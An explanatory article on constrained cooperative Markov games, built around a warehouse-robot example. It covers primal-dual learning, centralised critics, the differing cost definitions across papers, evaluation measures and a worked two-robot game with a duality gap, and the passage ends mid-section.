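# Constrained cooperative Markov games: the formal model and learning with central critics and decentralised actors

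## Budgets, partial views and teams trained together

A constrained cooperative Markov game is a mathematical model of a team that acts step by step, earns one shared reward and must keep a shared cost within a budget. Each member of the team, called an *agent*, chooses its own actions from what it can observe itself. The model belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and learning from the rewards. It combines safe reinforcement learning, which adds limits on harm or on the use of a resource, with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which deals with several learners that affect one another. Drone swarms and roads with several self-driving cars are typical applications.

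In an invented example, six robots carry parcels across a warehouse floor. Every parcel counts towards a delivery target for the whole fleet, and the operator accepts at most two collisions per shift on average. Suppose first that a single controller sees the entire floor and steers all six robots.

### One controller and one reward

The standard description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. In the warehouse, the state is the position and load of every robot together with the open orders, and an action is one command to each robot. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the reward is the number of parcels delivered in that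 step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once per step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a parcel that arrives 100 steps from now counts as about 0.37 of a parcel. Because outcomes are random, the controller maximises the expected return, J(π). The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller first takes action a and then follows the policy. The difference between the two is the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the policy averages 40 discounted deliveries from the current state, and first sending robot 3 down the centre aisle would average 41.5, that command has an advantage of 1.5.

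The controller isn't given these numbers, so it has to learn them. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes actor-critic learning, in which the *actor* is the policy and follows a gradient that depends on the *critic*, a learned estimate of value. After each step, the program compares the critic's old prediction with the reward just received plus the discounted new prediction. Suppose the critic predicted 40, one parcel arrived, and the critic again predicts 40 from the new state. The comparison gives 1 + 0.99 × 40 − 40 = 0.6, a rough estimate of the advantage. Because this is positive, the update makes the actor more likely to choose that command in that state.

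How much more likely is a delicate matter. Data from a simulator are expensive enough that one would like to take several learning steps on each batch, but doing so can push the policy so far that performance collapses. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, addresses this with a clipped objective:

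$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the actor's parameters, and ρ is the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action had probability 0.10 under the old policy. The objective stops improving once the action's probability rises above 0.12 if it turned out well, or falls below 0.08 if it turned out badly. Clipping therefore removes the incentive for larger changes, though they can still happen. If an update goes the wrong way, for instance by making a bad action more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the next step can correct the mistake.

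Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, mainly because its score on one task fell far below that of the initial random policy.

### A budget for collisions

PPO limits how far one update moves the policy. It puts no limit on collisions. For that the model needs a second signal, a *cost* c(s, a), which in the warehouse is 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. Costs add up along a shift just as rewards do, and have their own value functions and advantages. A *constrained Markov decision process* asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost J_c(π) is at most the budget d:

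$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

A limit on the expected number of collisions is fairly lenient, because a policy that has none on nine shifts and twenty on the tenth still meets a budget of two per shift. The warehouse constraint uses collisions per shift, but *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists other ways to write the constraint: a discounted sum, an average per step and a minimum probability of staying under the limit.

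Eitan Altman's 1999 work laid the foundations. As Kushwaha and colleagues report it, a finite problem of this kind always has an optimal policy that does not change over time, but that policy may have to randomise. In the warehouse, for example, suppose the controller can route everything through the centre, for 120 deliveries and four collisions per shift, or round the perimeter, for 80 deliveries and one collision. The centre plan exceeds the budget of two collisions, while the perimeter plan is one below it. The best permitted policy chooses the centre plan with probability one third at the start of each shift and the perimeter plan otherwise, which averages exactly two collisions and about 93.3 deliveries.

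In this warehouse, a fixed penalty w for each collision cannot replace the budget, because no value of w singles out the right policy. Subtracting the penalty from the reward makes the centre plan worth 120 − 4w and the perimeter plan 80 − w, which are equal at w = 13.3. If w is smaller, the controller always takes the centre and has twice the permitted collisions. If w is larger, it always takes the perimeter. At w = 13.3, every mixture of the two plans scores the same, including mixtures that break the budget.

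A penalty that works can also stop working when the rewards change. At w = 15, the controller keeps the robots on the perimeter. If a busy season then raises the centre plan to 150 deliveries, the controller sends every robot back through the centre under the same penalty, and collisions rise from one to four even though the operator's tolerance for them hasn't changed.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning generally. A penalty coefficient sets an exchange rate between the objective and the constrained quantity, but the requirement limits the level of that quantity, so finding an acceptable coefficient often takes trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In non-convex problems, which include most neural networks, the policy that minimises the penalised loss may not solve the constrained problem. They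 add that a penalty turns a firm requirement into something to trade away. Their position paper addresses requirements that are non-negotiable. If an operator would gladly accept a third collision for enough extra parcels, a penalty may describe the problem accurately.

The usual remedy keeps the penalty but lets it move. Write λ, the *multiplier*, for the price of one collision in deliveries, and fold the constraint into the objective:

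$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

A *primal-dual method* alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty weight λ and updating that weight by λ ← λ + α(J_c − d), where J_c is the policy's expected cost, d is the budget, α is a small step size and λ is never allowed below zero. The penalty for collisions therefore rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, a high final λ means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

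With α = 0.5 and a starting price of zero, the controller picks the centre plan, exceeds the collision budget by two, and the price rises by 1. This repeats for fourteen rounds, until the price reaches 14 and the controller switches to the perimeter. There it stays under budget by one collision per round, so the price falls to 13.5 and then to 13. At 13 the controller picks the centre again and the price returns to 14. The cycle of two perimeter rounds and one centre round then repeats. It averages two collisions and 93.3 deliveries per shift, which is the optimum, although no single round uses the optimal policy. Kushwaha and colleagues allow for this, saying that the solution at the final price may be a mixture of policies.

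At a penalty of 13.3, the objective above has a maximum of 93.3, the same as the best permitted policy achieves. The two values match because a single controller can blend its plans in any proportion, and deliveries and collisions then change in the same proportion. Both are linear in the share of time that the controller spends on each state-action pair, so a finite problem reduces to a linear program. However, the penalty does not keep collisions within budget in every round. Each of the first fourteen rounds had twice the permitted collisions, and these would have been physical collisions if the rounds had been run on a real floor.

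### Six robots, six partial views

The single controller was a simplifying assumption. With five possible moves per robot, it must choose among 5⁶ = 15,625 joint commands at every step, and it needs a fast and reliable link to every robot. In a more realistic setting, each robot sees only a few metres of aisle through its own camera and chooses its own moves, but the team still shares one reward. The model for such a team is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Since one camera image rarely shows everything a robot needs to know, each robot does well to act on its *history*, the record of what it has seen and done so far.

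The problem is far harder when each agent sees only part of the state. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024), the worst-case computation needed to solve a finite Markov decision process optimally grows polynomially with its size, while for a Dec-POMDP it grows essentially doubly exponentially. Finding the best team policy is therefore impractical for all but small problems, and learning is used to find a good policy instead.

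The obvious way to learn is to give every robot its own actor and critic and let it treat the others as part of the scenery. The trouble is that the scenery learns too. Suppose that early in training robot 2 waits at a certain junction nine times in ten. Robot 1, driving straight through, hits it one time in ten, and its critic learns an expected cost of 0.1. Then robot 2 discovers that waiting costs deliveries and begins to wait only four times in ten. The same action by robot 1, in the same state, now ends in a collision six times in ten. For two robots, with o₂ for what robot 2 sees in state s, the transition probabilities that robot 1 faces are

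$$P_1(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid o_2)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

and they change whenever π₂ does. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, point out that this breaks the assumptions behind the convergence of Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values. It also spoils the practice of learning from stored experience, because the stored steps come from a world that no longer exists.

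The shared reward is also a noisy learning signal. It depends on every robot's actions, so most of the variation one robot sees in it comes from the others. Lowe and colleagues analyse a toy team in which each member picks one of two actions and the team is rewarded only when all the choices match. The probability that a single sample moves learning in the right direction is proportional to 0.5^N, where N is the number of agents, so going from two agents to ten divides it by 256.

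### Training with more than the robots will see

The formula for robot 1 also shows how to avoid this problem, because its last factor, P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), does not depend on either robot's policy. If a critic takes both robots' actions as input, the transition probabilities therefore stay fixed while the policies change. Robot 1 cannot know during a shift what robot 2 is about to do, but a program that trains both robots in a simulator has a record of both robots' actions and can give them to the critic.

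This is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, or CTDE. In its actor-critic form, each robot acts in the simulator using only its own history. A central critic then learns from the joint record, and each actor shifts its action probabilities in the direction the critic's estimate favours. When training ends, the engineers discard the critic and load one actor onto each robot. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that critics may have central information as long as the policies do not rely on it, since the critics play no part in execution. Methods that choose actions directly from learned values cannot separate critic from actor so easily, because the robots still need the value function on the floor.

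The team remains decentralised even with a central critic. Amato stresses that the critic estimates the value of the agents' separate policies as they are, including the limits on what each agent can observe. Under suitable assumptions, training converges to a local optimum, a set of policies that no small change improves. At the end of 2024, Amato knew of no method that learns a globally optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP without a model of it.

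The idea of training a team together is older than deep learning. Amato traces it to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, in which a planner solves the problem for the whole team and gives each member its part, and then through the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs. Two groups published versions with neural networks and central critics at nearly the same time in 2017. MADDPG, from Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent its own central critic, so it also covers agents with conflicting rewards. COMA, from Foerster and colleagues, uses one central critic for a cooperative team and adds a way to estimate each agent's contribution to the result. Amato reports that neither method is still widely used, though central critics have become very common. All of this work maximises reward without a budget constraint.

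Its most durable descendant is MAPPO, which gives PPO a value function with central inputs. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) presented it in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* and compared it with IPPO, the same algorithm with a critic that has only local inputs. This comparison is the best check on how much the central information helps. On most maps of a StarCraft benchmark, the two were nearly level. One exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 94 or 86 per cent of games, depending on the critic's inputs, and IPPO won 70 per cent. In the card game Hanabi, IPPO scored 0.11 points more than MAPPO with two players, but 0.52 fewer with three, 1.05 fewer with four and 2.29 fewer with five.

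The benefit of a central critic seems to grow with team size in those tests, but this is not a general rule. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) concluded that a central critic is not strictly better, though they acknowledged that their theory rests on unrealistic assumptions. Amato, a co-author, explains that a central critic adapts better when teammates change their policies, but it passes the variation in their behaviour on to every actor's update and becomes hard to learn with many agents. IPPO was also not fully independent in those tests, because agents of the same type trained one common actor and critic on everybody's data, which is a form of centralised training.

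## The model: one reward, one cost, one budget, separate policies

MAPPO and IPPO maximise reward and ignore cost. Give the same kind of team a cost signal and a budget, and the result is a constrained cooperative Markov game. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, define it as a tuple, to which the version below adds one element, the observation distribution Ω:

$$\mathcal{G}=\langle \mathcal{N},\ \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{O}_i\},\ \Omega,\ \{\mathcal{A}_i\},\ P,\ r,\ c,\ \gamma,\ \rho_0,\ d\rangle$$

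| Symbol | Element | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒩 | The agents, 1 to n | Six robots |
| 𝒮 | The states | Positions and loads of all robots, with the open orders |
| 𝒪ᵢ | The observations that agent i can receive | The images its camera can produce |
| Ω | The chance of each observation in each state | How often a camera misses a robot behind a shelf |
| 𝒜ᵢ | The actions of agent i | Five possible moves |
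| P(s′ \| s, a) | The chance of each next state | How the floor changes after six simultaneous moves |
| r(s, a) | The shared reward | Parcels delivered in this step |
| c(s, a) | The shared cost | Collisions in this step |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.99 |
| ρ₀ | The distribution of starting states | Where the robots stand when a shift begins |
| d | The budget | Two collisions per shift |

In each step every agent receives an observation and picks an action. The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) then determines the shared reward, the shared cost and the chances of the next state. Over an episode these add up to

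$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

and the team's problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. (The warehouse budget counts collisions per shift, so there J_C has no discount.) On paper this is the problem that the single controller had. What changes is the set of policies among which the team may choose.

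### Policies that factorise

Each robot draws its action from its own distribution, given its own observation. The joint policy is therefore a product:

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$$

Suppose that, given what each robot currently sees, robot 1 enters a junction with probability 0.5 and robot 2 with probability 0.4. Because their policies randomise independently, both enter with probability 0.2. A single controller could send each robot in just as often without ever sending both at once, but separate policies can't. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, state explicitly that every agent randomises independently of the others, without common randomness. Training with a central critic does not remove this restriction, so the set of returns and costs the team can achieve remains non-convex.

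The formula above also makes the robots forgetful. Imagine that robot 1 sees a colleague turn into a blind side aisle. Two steps later its camera shows an empty junction, exactly as it would on a quiet morning. A policy that reads only the current image must treat the two situations alike, while a policy with memory can slow down in the first and drive on in the second. Such a policy replaces the observation with the local history:

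$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}),\qquad h_{i,t}=(o_{i,0},\,a_{i,0},\,o_{i,1},\,a_{i,1},\,\dots,\,o_{i,t})$$

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) uses this form, except that each agent may also read an optional message from teammates. The history includes past actions because a robot that randomises cannot work them out from its old observations. Since the history grows with every step, learned policies usually keep a fixed-size summary of it in a recurrent network.

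With memory, a robot can use what it saw earlier, but it still has no access to what its teammates saw or how much of the budget they have used. A robot in the far corner can't tell when the fleet has had the two collisions its budget allows, so it can't respond by acting more cautiously for the rest of the shift.

### The missing observation distribution

The expected cost of a policy that reads observations is defined only if the model specifies how observations arise. For example, suppose a robot follows the rule "wait if you see another robot". If its camera misses one robot in ten, it will enter one in ten of the occupied junctions it reaches, but with a perfect camera it will enter none. P, r and c are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the expected cost on their own.

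*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, a reissue of work from the early 2000s) includes a joint table of observation probabilities for all agents, which can express correlated errors, such as a cloud of dust that blinds two cameras at once. Shmueli and Shperberg give each agent a separate distribution over observations in each state. *DeCOM* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses a fixed function from the state to each agent's observation, so any sensor noise has to be part of the state. The paper defines this function in the text but does not include it in the tuple.

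Patel and Truong list the observation spaces but omit the distribution. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, omit both, though their policies also read observations. These omissions have little effect on the experiments, because the simulator generates the observations whatever the tuple contains. They matter more to anyone who wants to prove something about the game or check whether two papers study the same game.

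### Whose cost, counted how

The papers also define cost differently, which changes which policies count as safe. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own cost functions and limits. In its formal model, the agents have separate policies, but each one sees the full state.

| Work | Cost | Budget | What each policy reads |
|---|---|---|---|
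| Gu and colleagues | Each agent's own, depending on the state and its own action | A limit for each agent and each cost; discounted | The full state |
| Yang and colleagues (DeCOM) | Each agent's own, of several types, averaged over the team | A limit for each type; discounted | Own observation, plus provisional actions of neighbours |
| Patel and Truong (Co2PO) | Shared in the model; mean of the agents' costs in the experiments | Discounted in the model; plain episode sum in the experiments | Own observation, plus messages |
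| Zheng and colleagues (SafeDiSTL) | Shared | Discounted in the general model; plain episode sum in their own constraint | Own observation |
| Shmueli and Shperberg (CA-MAMBA) | Each agent's own, averaged over the team | Plain episode sum | Own history, plus an optional message |
| Khan and Subramanian | Shared, of one or more types | Discounted | Own history, plus the observations common to all |

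A team can meet a budget on its mean cost even if one agent incurs all the cost. If three robots have costs of 0, 0 and 30, their mean is 10, so the team meets a budget of 10. If each robot had a separate limit of 10, the third would exceed its limit by 20. The possible excess grows with the size of the team. With 500 agents, as in the largest experiment of Yang and colleagues, a mean budget of 1 allows one agent to have a cost of 500 if the others have none. Separate limits of 10 are stricter than a mean budget of 10, because any team that meets them also meets the mean budget, but the converse does not hold.

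Separate costs for each agent also require someone to decide which agent is responsible for each cost. Zheng and colleagues describe three warehouse robots that carry one rigid load into an obstacle, a crash that is hard to attribute to any one of them. In the model of Gu and colleagues, an agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action. They justify this with the example of a car that runs a red light and affects other drivers later, through the traffic it disturbs. This justification is weaker when two robots enter the same square in the same step, because neither move alone causes the collision. The model can assign a cost to the collision only afterwards, once the state records it.

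Discounting the cost allows more violations late in the game. At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, of a violation at the start, so a discounted budget of 2 would allow 40 collisions at that step in every shift. Discounting is still useful in theory because it keeps the total cost finite however long the game runs. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100. Zheng and colleagues drop the discount from their constraint so that a violation counts the same whenever it occurs.

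Readers therefore have to convert budgets to compare them across papers. A team with a steady cost of 0.025 per step accumulates 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps, but only about 2.5 with the discount. A discounted budget of 25 would allow the same team ten times the cost per step. *Co2PO* uses the discounted sum in its problem statement and the plain sum in its experiments, so its defined budget and its reported budget are different quantities.

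All six versions bound an expected cost, so an optimal policy can also choose an action after an observation has raised that action's expected cost above the budget. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a single rover that must pass through one of two tunnels and may incur an expected cost of at most 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has rocks with probability 0.5, and rocks cost 10 in wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. Before the rover chooses, a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports whether tunnel A has rocks. It reports rocks in half of all runs, and the expected cost of tunnel A is then 8. The optimal policy still sends the rover into tunnel A, because the expected cost in the other runs is 2 and the average over all runs is 5.

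Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and trace it to the form of the constraint, so a better algorithm would not remove it. They propose requiring the expected total cost to stay within the limit from every history onward. This is harder to apply to a team, because no single robot holds the history that must be checked. A stricter alternative is a limit that must hold in every state.

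### Why the best policy may need a coin

Without a budget, a team never needs to randomise. If all robots but one keep their policies fixed, the team's return is an average over the remaining robot's random choices, so at least one deterministic policy for that robot does at least as well. Replacing each robot's policy in turn this way makes the whole team deterministic without lowering its return. With a budget, the argument fails because a replacement that preserves the return may raise the cost.

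Under a cost budget, a random policy can earn more than any deterministic one. Suppose two robots can each take the centre aisle or the perimeter. A robot in the centre delivers 20 more parcels per shift than one on the perimeter, but if both use the centre, they collide once per shift on average. The operator allows an average of 0.25 collisions per shift. The best deterministic plan within this budget sends one robot through the centre and the other around the perimeter, for 20 extra parcels. If the second robot instead takes the centre on a random quarter of its shifts, the expected number of collisions is exactly 0.25 per shift and the expected number of extra parcels rises to 25.

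Khan and Subramanian therefore treat deterministic policies as too narrow for a team with constraints. In Ho and colleagues' model, where the limit applies from every history onward, a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever some policy meets the limit. So randomisation is needed when the limit applies only to an average over histories, which is also why the rover can drive into the rocks.

### How hard the exact problem is

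Bernstein and colleagues settled the complexity of the problem without a budget. They ask whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward over a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. For a Markov decision process, this question is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. For a single agent with partial observation, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time. For two or more agents with partial observation, it is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

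The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps when actions can depend on past observations. Suppose a robot receives one of two observations before each of five binary choices. It can have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different observation histories and needs an action for each, which gives 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, deterministic policies. A sixth step raises the number to 2¹²⁶. If the robot instead uses the same memoryless rule at every step, there are only four deterministic policies.

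Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tile types can cover an n-by-n floor, subject to rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. In the game, the environment shows each of two agents a random floor position, one bit at a time, and each agent then names a tile for the position it saw. The team loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can avoid ever losing a point only if both follow the same complete, valid tiling. The game lasts only about 4 log n steps, so a short description of it represents an exponentially large floor.

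The planner in this proof knows the whole model and computes both policies centrally, so central training does not make the worst case easier. The difficulty comes from the limited information each agent has when it acts. With three agents, the problem stays NEXP-complete even if their pooled observations always reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues show this by adding a third agent that can identify the state but cannot influence anything.

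The constrained game is at least as hard as the unconstrained one, because setting every cost to zero recovers the unconstrained game. Learning therefore again aims for a good policy rather than the best one, though a particular warehouse may be much easier than the worst case. Using only policies that depend on the current observation makes the search space far smaller, but gives up any extra reward that memory would have made possible.

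### From planning to learning

Researchers first added the budget to this family of models in planning, where the algorithm receives the full model in advance. *Sample-Based Policy Iteration for Constrained DEC-POMDPs* (Wu, Jennings and Chen, 2012) introduced the constrained Dec-POMDP for teams with limited resources, such as battery-powered drones that search for disaster survivors. It added a set of cost functions and upper bounds to the usual tuple, because even domain experts find it difficult to balance several resources inside one reward function.

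The algorithm builds the policies backwards from the last step. At each step it samples situations the team might reach and the cost incurred by then. It then improves the policies with a nonlinear program that keeps the expected remaining cost within what is left of the budget. The policies are randomised, partly to avoid the losses of deterministic ones and partly because a solver can adjust probabilities smoothly. The model fits the drone example imperfectly because a battery has a hard capacity, while the constraint only bounds expected consumption. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint and still strand some drones.

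Learning methods do not need the model. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) claimed the first multi-agent actor-critic algorithms for the constrained, fully cooperative setting. The algorithms minimise a common cost under limits on common penalties, so their "penalty" is what most later papers call cost. One of the three algorithms trains a single actor for all agents, another trains each agent in isolation, and the third uses central critics with a separate actor for each agent, which is the structure later work adopted.

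In that version, one critic learns the value of the objective combined with the penalties, weighted by the multiplier, and another learns the value of the penalties alone. After each step, all actors adjust their action probabilities using the first critic's prediction error. The multiplier changes in proportion to the second critic's estimate minus the threshold, in smaller steps so that the policies have time to adapt to each new value. This update departs from the stated problem, in which the threshold limits the penalty expected from the start of an episode. The update instead compares the threshold with the penalty still expected from the team's current state. Little penalty remains late in an episode, so the multiplier may end up too low.

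Two years later, Yang and colleagues presented DeCOM as the first framework for constrained cooperative multi-agent learning, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the earlier algorithms. They did use the name "constrained cooperative Markov game" and included partial observations in its definition. Diddigi and colleagues had defined policies on the full state, although each actor in their centralised algorithm received only its own part of that state.

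### Measuring whether a team keeps its budget

Diddigi and colleagues tested their algorithms with two agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent had to reach a target, and the team received a penalty of 1 whenever both entered the same square. The researchers trained each algorithm ten times under thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, averaged the penalty of each trained policy over 10,000 test episodes, and reported the median of the ten runs. Using so many episodes gives a precise average for each policy, but the median can be within the threshold while as many as five of the ten runs exceed it.

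Patel and Truong define a fuller set of measures, based on evaluations at regular checkpoints during training. *Final cost* is the mean episode cost at the last checkpoint, and *peak cost* is the highest mean at any checkpoint. The *violation rate* is the share of evaluation episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. It can be high when the mean is within budget and low when the mean is over. With a budget of two collisions, a fleet that has three collisions on six shifts out of ten and none on the others averages 1.8, which is within budget, but its violation rate is 60 per cent. A fleet with 30 collisions on one shift and none on the other nine averages three, which is over budget, but its violation rate is only 10 per cent. Since the model constrains the mean, the violation rate can supplement the mean but not replace it.

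*Feasible return* combines reward and compliance in one number, and Patel and Truong define it in two ways. In their problem statement it is the return if the policy's cost is within budget and zero otherwise. That works as long as returns are positive; with negative returns, a policy that breaks the budget would score higher than one that keeps it. In their experiments it is the best return among all checkpoints whose measured cost was within budget:

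$$R_{\text{feas}}=\max_{t}\{\hat R_t:\hat C_t\le d\}$$

The second definition is optimistic because it selects the best checkpoint after seeing the evaluation results. Suppose a policy's true cost is 27, the budget is 25, and the measured mean has a standard error of 2. A single evaluation has about a 16 per cent chance of showing the policy within budget. With 20 checkpoints that have this same true cost and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears to comply is about 97 per cent. Choosing the highest measured return among those that pass also favours returns that were overestimated by chance.

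A method can also score well on this measure even if it ends training far over budget. On the velocity tasks in *Co2PO*, where simulated robots must not move too fast, plain MAPPO has a mean feasible return of 866 although its mean final cost is 525. A version of MAPPO that penalises cost has a mean final cost of 1.54. Plain MAPPO evidently produced some checkpoints that were within budget before it learned fast policies that exceeded it.

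Patel and Truong also evaluate with deterministic actions, as is common. If a policy needs to choose at random, this tests a different policy from the one training produced. In the two-aisle example, the second robot's most likely choice is the perimeter, so a deterministic test would show no collisions and only 20 extra parcels. If the allowance were raised to 0.6 collisions, the best policy would send that robot through the centre on 60 per cent of its shifts. In a deterministic test, the robot would go through the centre every time, and the result would be one collision per shift, even though the policy as trained stays within its budget. An evaluator can avoid both this error and the risk of reporting a checkpoint that scored best by luck by choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and running it as trained on a fresh set.

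## A two-robot game where no price on cost gives the best policy

In the two-aisle example, only one robot had to randomise, and it could do so on its own. A budget is harder to use well when two robots have to coordinate their random choices. The lifting game below is close to the smallest case where this happens. The game is invented, and the calculations for it don't come from a published paper.

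Two robots stand at opposite ends of a heavy crate, and each either lifts or waits. The crate moves only if both lift. If at least one robot lifts, the aisle closes to other traffic, which costs 1. The operator accepts a closed aisle in half of all rounds on average, so the budget is 1/2.

| | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 lifts | Reward 1, cost 1 | Reward 0, cost 1 |
| Robot 1 waits | Reward 0, cost 1 | Reward 0, cost 0 |

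If both robots see the same coin toss, they can both lift on heads and both wait on tails. Their average reward is then 1/2, and their average cost equals the budget. No team can do better within the budget, because every unit of reward comes with a unit of cost.

Without the coin, robot 1 lifts with probability p and robot 2 independently with probability q. The crate moves with probability pq, and the aisle stays open with probability (1−p)(1−q). The team's problem is

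$$\max_{p,q}\ pq\quad\text{subject to}\quad(1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac12$$

The aisle stays open with probability k = (1 − p)(1 − q), so pq = 1 + k − [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so for any k the reward pq is largest at p = q = 1 − √k, where it equals (1 − √k)². This is largest at the smallest permitted k, which is 1/2. Each robot then lifts with probability of about 0.293, and the team earns 3/2 − √2, or about 0.086.

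That is about a sixth of what the coin would give. In 41.4 per cent of rounds one robot lifts alone, which closes the aisle without moving anything, and these rounds use up most of the budget.

### What the best price promises

Put a price λ on each closed aisle and fold the budget into the objective, as in the single-controller warehouse:

$$L(p,q,\lambda)=pq-\lambda\big[1-(1-p)(1-q)-\tfrac12\big]$$

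When the price λ is fixed, the team has no budget to meet, so it does not need to randomise. It scores 1 − λ/2 if both robots lift, λ/2 if both wait, and −λ/2 if only one lifts. The best score is therefore the larger of 1 − λ/2 and λ/2.

For any policy within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the policy's score is at least its reward. The best score at any price is therefore an upper bound on what the team can earn within budget. The lowest of these bounds is 1/2, at λ = 1. The best independent policy earns 0.086. The difference between this and the lowest bound, √2 − 1 or about 0.414, is the *duality gap*. In this game it equals the share of rounds in which one robot lifts alone.

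| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each lifts independently with probability 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each lifts independently with probability 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.5 | 0.086 |

With one controller, every mixture of two tied plans scored the same at the critical price, but independent robots lower their score by mixing. If each robot lifts with probability p, the score at λ = 1 is 2(p − 1/2)², which is 1/2 at p = 0 and p = 1 and zero at p = 1/2. The best permitted policy's cost equals the budget, so it scores 0.086 at every price. One of the two pure plans always scores at least 1/2, so no price makes the best permitted policy score highest.

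Not every team has a gap. In the two-aisle example, the best price is 20 parcels per collision. It gives an upper bound of 25 extra parcels, which the independent robots reach. At that price, putting both robots in the centre ties with putting one in the centre and one on the perimeter. The two plans differ only in one robot's action, so that robot can mix them on its own. In the lifting game, moving between the tied plans means changing both robots' actions at once.

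### Why the price keeps swinging

When the primal-dual method runs on the lifting game with a step size of 0.3 and a starting price of zero, both robots lift at first. The cost exceeds the budget by 0.5, so the price rises by 0.15 each round. After seven rounds the price is 1.05 and both robots wait. The cost is then 0.5 under budget, so the price falls to 0.90, both robots lift again, and the method alternates between these two outcomes forever.

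The alternation has an average reward of 1/2 and an average cost of 1/2 per round, the same as the coin. Both robots switch plans at the same moment, so the round number coordinates them as the coin did. An engineer who stops training and loads the last policies onto the robots gets only one of the two plans, so either the aisle is closed in every round or the crate never moves. Averaging each robot's own lifting probability doesn't help either, because it gives p = q = 1/2, with a reward of 0.25 and a cost of 0.75.

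Smaller steps do not fix this. At λ = √2 − 1, the gradient of L is zero at the best permitted policy, but that policy is a saddle point. The score stays the same if only one robot changes its probability, but it rises slightly if both raise theirs by 0.01, and the next gradient step pushes them further in the same direction. Simultaneous gradient steps on the probabilities and the price move away from the solution unless they start exactly on it.

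### Occupation measures and the general result

The gap is not peculiar to crates. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that constrained team problems can have one even when every agent sees the full state, so partial views are not the cause. Their proof describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time that the team spends in state s while taking the joint action a:

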